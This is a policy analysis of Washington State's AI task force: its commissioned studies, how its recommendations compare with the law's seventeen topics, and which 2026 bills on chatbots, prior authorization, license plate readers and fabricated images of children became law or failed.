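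The task force was free to make a recommendation on energy and data centers. The objection about scope has some support in the law, which does not list either among its seventeen topics, but the list only set out what the task force had to study, and members had added a subcommittee on climate and energy at their first meeting. The better reason for leaving the subject to others was that the Governor's group and the utility regulator had more expertise in it.

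### The supporting studies

The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists three studies that the task force commissioned: a summary of AI's risks and benefits, an overview of state and federal law that applies to AI, and a survey of workers.

The legal overview bears on a debate that began with the task force in 2024, when some witnesses thought existing law was enough. Rose Feliciano of TechNet was still asking on April 24 for recommendations that fitted existing law. The AGO released the overview with the final report, after members had voted on everything, so the public could not use it to judge the task force's drafts. Legislators can still use it when they write bills.

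The worker survey opened in January 2026. The Stand's *How does AI impact you?* (2026) invited employed and unemployed workers to take part, as well as students who would soon be looking for jobs. The online form took five to ten minutes. It asked people about:

- their current employment and, if they wished, their demographic background;
- how familiar they were with AI tools, and what they thought of them;
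- how they expected AI to affect their work, soon and in the long term;
- their AI skills.

Because people chose whether to answer, the results cannot show what share of all Washington workers holds a given view. Someone who has lost work to AI, or who uses it enthusiastically, has more reason to respond than someone who rarely thinks about it. The invitation in The Stand was also more likely to reach union members, because The Stand is the Labor Council's own news site.

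Selecting people at random can reduce this problem. For *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults from a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI then weighted the answers to match the national workforce. The Washington survey is more useful for learning what kinds of problems workers report than for measuring how common those problems are.

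It also came late. The AGO published the results almost ten weeks after the task force had rejected the two union proposals.

### What the law asked for and what it got

The reports and studies touch on nearly all of the law's seventeen topics, but many recommendations don't address the hardest part of their topic. The letters in the table match those in the law's list.

| Topic | What the task force delivered | Main gap |
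|---|---|---|
| Research on benefits and risks (a) | A commissioned study | No clear gap |
| Existing protections and remedies (b, p) | A legal overview and one proposed change to criminal law | Penalties or an enforcer for the proposed duties on high-risk systems |
| Ethical principles (c) | NIST's principles, plus one from WaTech | No clear gap |
| High-risk uses (d) | Four factors for identifying them | How to weigh the factors, and which uses to ban |
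| Grants and incentives (e) | A grant program | A secure source of money |
| Appropriate uses and limits (f) | Proposals for insurers, police, employers and companion chatbots | Limits on most other government uses |
| Legal use of training data (g) | Disclosure by developers | Which data developers may use |
| Understandable systems (j) | Disclosure, and a principle of explainability | A general duty to explain AI decisions |
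| Discrimination, racial equity and civil liberties (h, i, k, l) | A fairness principle, and disclosure of how developers check for bias | A general duty to prevent or report discrimination |
| Educating the public (m) | Money for schools, colleges and teacher training | Education for other adults |
| Voice and likeness, and AI in employment decisions (n) | Workplace guidelines | A recommendation on copies of a person's voice or likeness |
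| State guidelines (o) | Human review of insurers' refusals, and testing of companion chatbots | Security testing of high-risk systems in general |
| A continuing committee (q) | A proposed advisory body | A host, a budget and a bill |

The gap on training data matters most to writers, artists and others whose work developers use, and the gap on voice and likeness matters most to actors and singers.

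Several recommendations address privacy, but none would give residents general rights over their personal data. The AGO took up that subject separately in its first Data Privacy Report, published on August 14, 2026, where it asked lawmakers for stronger protections and enforcement. WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) notes that Washington still has no comprehensive consumer privacy law, although Washington's own proposals inspired other states to pass such laws.

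Tribal data sovereignty was not on the law's list, and none of the eleven recommendations addresses it.

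## Which recommendations became law, and did the task force cause it?

Four bills that fully or partly match the task force's recommendations became law in March 2026. The recommendations probably caused little of this. Legislators introduced the prior authorization bill before the task force voted on that subject, and they passed the chatbot law before the task force voted on chatbots. The law on police use of AI grew out of a dispute over immigration enforcement. The law on fabricated images of children is the one the task force most likely influenced.

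The Washington State Attorney General's Office counts four recommendations enacted "in whole or in part" out of eight that had bills. Brewer matches each one to its bill:

| Recommendation | Task force vote | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated images of children | December 2024 | SB 5105 | Law |
| Prior authorization | September 2025 | SB 5395 | Law |
| Police use of AI | August 2025 | SB 6002 | Law, for license plate readers only |
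| Companion chatbots | April 2026 | HB 2225 | Law |
| High-risk AI systems | September 2025 | HB 2157 and SB 6284 | Failed before a floor vote |
| Training data | September 2025 | HB 1168 | Failed |
| Innovation grants | September 2025 | HB 1833 | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Workplace guidelines | September 2025 | Amendment to HB 1833 | Rejected |
| NIST principles | August 2025 | None | No bill |
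| Education | September 2025 | None | No bill; a budget matter |
| Permanent advisory body | April 2026 | None | No bill |

### HB 2225: companion chatbots

HB 2225 covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes most customer service bots, along with certain video game characters, voice assistants and teaching tools. From January 1, 2027, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a chatbot's operator to:

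- tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexual content and manipulation out of conversations with minors, for example excessive praise, imitation of a romance, or a show of loneliness when the child wants to leave;
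- follow a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services, and publish how it works and how many referrals it produced in the previous year.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates this act as the most prescriptive of the chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington. The act still omits parts of the draft that the task force discussed on April 10. It does not require independent testing, has no privacy rules for minors, and allows software alone to handle a user in crisis. It also does not require operators to find out how old their users are.

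Section 6 makes every violation of the act, which sets no penalty of its own, an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Both the attorney general and private citizens can enforce the Consumer Protection Act. A private plaintiff normally has to prove five things: that the defendant's conduct was unfair or deceptive, that it occurred in trade or commerce, that it affects the public interest, that the plaintiff's business or property was injured, and that the conduct caused the injury. Under Section 6, a violation establishes the first three.

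Suppose a chatbot claims to be human and a lonely subscriber keeps paying for it. The subscriber would not have to argue that the claim was deceptive, but would have to show that it cost them money. Distress alone is not an injury to business or property. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages, which a court may triple, and legal fees, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). (The Future of Privacy Forum's chart mentions statutory damages in Washington, but HB 2225 sets no fixed sum per violation.)

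Ryan Calo, the University of Washington law professor, called the act "blood in the water for the plaintiffs' bar" at the August panel that GeekWire (2026) covered. He also expected courts to treat a violation as negligence in itself, which would help families whose loss is not financial. He may have overstated this, because under a Washington statute, RCW 5.40.050, breaking a law is generally only evidence of negligence, which a jury can weigh with other evidence.

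### SB 5395: prior authorization

SB 5395 keeps the core of the task force's recommendation by letting software approve a treatment but allowing only a clinician to deny one as medically unnecessary. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and most of it took effect on June 11, 2026.

The law is stricter on human review than the task force's proposal, which set no minimum standard for it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires the reviewing clinician to consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The insurer must also state the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw a denial. These requirements make it harder to approve the software's refusals without reading them, though the law sets no minimum time for a review.

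The law's rules on auditing are weaker than what the task force recommended. The task force wanted independent auditors to check the tools' accuracy and report the results to regulators or the public. The law lets insurers review their own tools, but the state insurance commissioner may audit their policies for using AI and write further rules. The law also leaves out the managed care organizations that serve Medicaid patients, though legislators wrote that they intend to include them "as soon as feasible."

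### SB 6002: license plate readers

The task force proposed that police disclose every AI tool they use, without restricting any of them. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) covers only automated license plate readers, which it restricts heavily, and never mentions artificial intelligence.

Since March 30, 2026, agencies may use these cameras only for listed purposes, such as finding stolen cars and missing people, investigating more serious crimes, and enforcing parking rules. They may not use the cameras for immigration enforcement or collect data at schools, courts, places of worship or food banks. In most cases they must delete the data within 21 days. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and anyone injured by a violation can sue.

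Only the disclosure rules resemble the recommendation. Agencies must register their systems with the Washington State Attorney General's Office and, by December 2027, begin publishing annual reports that include camera locations and the number of stops and arrests. By late August 2026, the office had listed 58 registered agencies but had not verified what they certified about their systems. Police have no new duty to disclose crime-prediction software or to attest that they have checked reports written with AI.

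Tee Sannon of ACLU-Washington, a task force member, said the bill "does not provide meaningful protections for peoples' privacy." Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Yasmin Trudeau, called it the strongest in the country but "the floor, not the ceiling."

### SB 5105: fabricated images of children

Legislators dropped the "identifiable" condition, as the task force had asked, but only for obscene images. Prosecutors must therefore show that the image appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. They do not have to prove that the child exists. Prosecutors now have ten years to bring charges, up from three, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2ESSB 5105* (2026).

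Legislators added the obscenity test because of the First Amendment. Defense lawyers pointed to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. Supporters replied that the federal statute had no obscenity test and that courts had upheld a later one that included such a test.

An early version of the bill replaced "identifiable" with "obscene." As a critic noted in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5105* (2025), this would have legalized some fabricated images of real, known children. The final law covers both images of an identifiable child and obscene images of any child. It took effect on June 11, 2026, and police and prosecutors enforce it like any other criminal law.

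### Did the recommendations lead to the laws?

The timing of SB 5105 is the most consistent with task force influence. The task force voted on December 16, 2024. Four days later, Senator Manka Dhingra filed a bill on the subject, the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5094* (2025). Senator Tina Orwall introduced SB 5105 on December 23, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 5105*. Cascade PBS's *Washington lawmakers weigh new artificial intelligence regulations* (2025) linked both bills to the recommendation.

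But a week is a short time to draft a criminal bill, so the senators may have started before the vote. The Washington House Democrats' *Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen Protections Against Sexual Exploitation Clears Both Chambers* (2026) credits prosecutors, investigators and a different body, the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force. The AGO, which ran the AI task force, also sent a witness to support SB 5105. Most likely, the same officials brought the problem to both the task force and legislators. The recommendation did not make the bill move quickly either. The Senate passed it in February 2025, and the House took another thirteen months.

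SB 5395 may have influenced the task force's recommendation, rather than the other way around. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5395* (2025) shows that the bill already had provisions on AI in February 2025, seven months before the task force voted. The Washington State Medical Association developed the bill with the state hospital association and a surgical practice, and called it the third prior authorization bill the association had helped pass since 2020 (WSMA (2026)). The bill's supporters did not need the task force to give them the idea, although the recommendation may have helped them in 2026.

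SB 6002 came after the police recommendation, but the Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026) attributes the bill to worries that federal immigration agencies could get plate data from local police, and to the costly public records requests cities were receiving for the same data. This account does not mention the task force.

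The chatbot recommendation cannot have caused the chatbot law. Governor Ferguson signed the law on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), exactly a month before the task force voted. Ferguson had requested the bill, and he had also proposed the task force when he was attorney general, so both originated with him. Senator Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Senate version, told KNKX (2026) that she had not seen "responsible oversight" in the products on the market.

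Legislators rarely cited the task force as a reason for their bills. The opening findings of HB 2225, SB 5395 and SB 6002 do not mention it. Paula Sardinas, a task force member, testified for SB 5105 on behalf of the Washington Build Back Black Alliance, but the staff summaries of the bill's hearings do not mention the task force's recommendation. The summaries are short, so they could have left out a witness's reference to it.

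HB 2225 and SB 5395 have one link to SB 5838, the 2024 law that created the task force. All three define artificial intelligence in the same words, but the Legislature wrote that definition before the task force existed.

### Members' own bills

No task force member was the lead sponsor of any of the four laws, but members were the lead sponsors of several of the bills that failed. Senator Marko Liias sponsored SB 6284 on high-risk AI, and Representative Clyde Shavers sponsored its House companion and HB 1168 on training data.

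The companion bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2667* (2026), has the clearest link to the task force of any bill in 2026. It would have accepted NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as models for managing risk, as the task force recommended. It would also have created the proposed workplace advisory group and extended the task force by a year, with a final report in July 2027.

The task force endorsed some proposals that had already been introduced in the Legislature. In December 2023, before SB 5838 passed, Shavers filed a bill against algorithmic discrimination (the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2024)). HB 1168 and HB 1833 were also under consideration in early 2025, months before the task force voted on training data and grants.

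Washington also passed AI laws that the task force had not recommended. The only one in 2025 was HB 1205, which, according to GeekWire, makes it a crime to knowingly distribute a forged digital likeness to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, or for another unlawful purpose.

The other was Shavers's HB 1170, which takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2026). Providers of certain generative AI systems will have to include provenance data, a record of where content came from, in what their systems create or substantially alter. The attorney general will enforce this under the Consumer Protection Act (Washington State Legislature, *Senate Bill Report*, 2026). This is close to the approach that Ryan Harkins of Microsoft favored when the task force discussed the bill in July 2025, so the meetings may have had some effect beyond the listed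 recommendations.

HB 1170 passed the House by only 56–37. Opponents called it unworkable and said California, which had a similar law, had not yet solved the technical problems. One objection in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) was that the government would be embedding its own message in users' speech. The Transparency Coalition and the State Labor Council supported the bill.

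### Why the broader bills failed

Representative Cindy Ryu introduced HB 2157 on December 16, 2025, two weeks after the interim report (FastDemocracy's *HB 2157*). The bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. Liias's SB 6284 followed in January. Adamack's *Policy Committee Cutoff in WA* (2026), written for an association of credit unions, reports that legislators had introduced more than 20 AI bills that session and that both of these survived the first deadline.

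Neither bill got much further. SB 6284 had a hearing in Ways and Means, the Senate's budget committee, on February 6 but never left the committee (LegiScan's *WA SB6284* (2026)). HB 2157 went into the House Rules Committee's "X" file, for bills that will not advance, on February 19 (LegiList's *HB 2157* (2026)). The session lasted only 60 days, which left little time to rewrite complicated bills.

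Technology companies opposed both. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, testified that HB 2157 was vague and would raise costs (CCIA (2026)). In a letter on SB 6284, CCIA argued that:

- a recruiter who used AI only to sort résumés could not tell whether the law applied;
- a new impact assessment after each substantial change would slow down software that companies update weekly or daily;
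- large companies could afford these assessments and startups could not, which would protect the large companies from competition;
- private lawsuits would follow, with little evidence of injury;
- Colorado had passed a similar law in 2024 and then repeatedly delayed it.

The Colorado example was strong, since that state's governor had signed the law with reservations and its legislators could not agree on how to fix it. Other points in CCIA's letter do not fit HB 2667, which the Legislature filed as SB 6284's companion. The bill let only the attorney general sue, gave first-time violators 60 days to fix the problem, and excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments. It covered AI only if the deployer gave it more weight than any other factor in a decision, so the recruiter would probably have been exempt. CCIA may have reused its objections to HB 2157, since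 its letter gives SB 6284 that bill's title.

The bill's supporters should have worried more about the narrow definition, because an employer could let software reject most applicants and still argue that a manager's interview counted for more in the final choice.

Consumer advocates wanted stronger enforcement. Jon Pincus, who writes a newsletter on privacy, supported HB 2157 and said a civil remedy was especially important while the state was short of money (Pincus, in *HB 2157 (High-risk AI systems) testimony, follow-up mail, and thoughts on amendments*). An attorney general with a small budget can bring only a few cases. The civil remedy in the bill was a compromise, which Brewer describes as court-ordered relief without damages. A court could have stopped the use of a discriminatory hiring tool, but could not have awarded money to the applicants it had rejected.

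Yuki Ishizuka of the AGO told GeekWire that the bills that passed dealt with sectors where "the consumer harm was more clear," and that it is harder to connect governance or transparency bills to harm to people. This political explanation fits HB 1168. Few people will read a list of training datasets, even if researchers could use it to find bias, while a parent can easily imagine what a manipulative chatbot might do to a child.

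Industry's positions fit the same pattern. CCIA opposed the high-risk bills but registered as "Other," neither for nor against, on the Senate's chatbot bill (CCIA). HB 1833, which would have helped startups through grants, was also narrow, but it cost money and died in Ways and Means after passing the House. The state's budget problems are the most likely reason, since the task force itself had made state money depend on matching funds.

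Supporters of workplace rules had tried to attach them to HB 1833, but that amendment also failed. It would have linked a subsidy favored by businesses to guidelines sought by labor. Representative Mia Gregerson, who sponsored some of the comprehensive bills, told GeekWire that Washington was "so behind" other states.

### Federal pressure

Legislators considered these bills under pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that asked Congress to override state AI laws with a "minimally-burdensome" national policy. The order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court and threatened states' broadband funding.

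The order did not cancel any state law. Congress would have to act for federal law to displace state law, which is called preemption, and it had not done so when GeekWire reported on the order's effects in August 2026. The order exempted child safety laws and states' own use of AI from the preemption it proposed. Those exemptions would protect SB 5105, the rules for minors in HB 2225 and probably SB 6002. HB 1170 and the chatbot rules for adults are more exposed to preemption.

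Other states yielded to federal pressure. Colorado repealed its AI law and passed a milder one, and Utah legislators withdrew a bill on the most advanced AI models after the administration sent them a critical memo. Virginia legislators cited the federal threats, and no AI regulation has gained traction there. Washington's Legislature passed HB 2225 and HB 1170 despite the order. The order may have made some legislators more cautious about the high-risk bills, which resembled the Colorado law it singled out, but the industry's objections and the short session are enough to explain why those bills failed. Ishizuka said any federal law should contain meaningful regulation and leave states able to protect their residents.

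### The 2027 session

The bills that failed expired with the 2025–2026 biennium, so sponsors have to reintroduce them in 2027. Brewer expects the high-risk proposals to return, but Ryu has left the House to run for the Senate, so someone else in the House may have to lead on the subject.

Shavers has been working on a different approach. His draft, as Brewer described it in August 2026, would change Washington's product liability law to give developers and deployers a rebuttable shield against lawsuits. To qualify, a company would have to document its risk testing, disclose known risks and, if minors were likely to use the product, build in safeguards for them. A person harmed by the product could still try to overcome the shield in court.

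The draft would also create a "regulatory sandbox" at the Department of Commerce. Companies could test AI systems for up to 18 months with relief from certain rules, as long as they reported quarterly. Brewer expected legislators to file some version of the bill in December, before the session begins.

The draft offers companies some protection from lawsuits if they test their systems and make disclosures, while HB 2157 would have imposed duties on them. This could win over some of the startups that feared compliance costs. It would also make it harder for injured people to sue, while consumer advocates wanted to give them more power to do so. Much of the draft's effect would depend on how thorough the testing had to be, because under a weak requirement a company could earn the protection with paperwork.

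Gregerson has a narrower plan for AI's effects on jobs. Her district includes Seattle-Tacoma International Airport and many Uber drivers, and she hopes to get state money to retrain those who lose work to self-driving cars.
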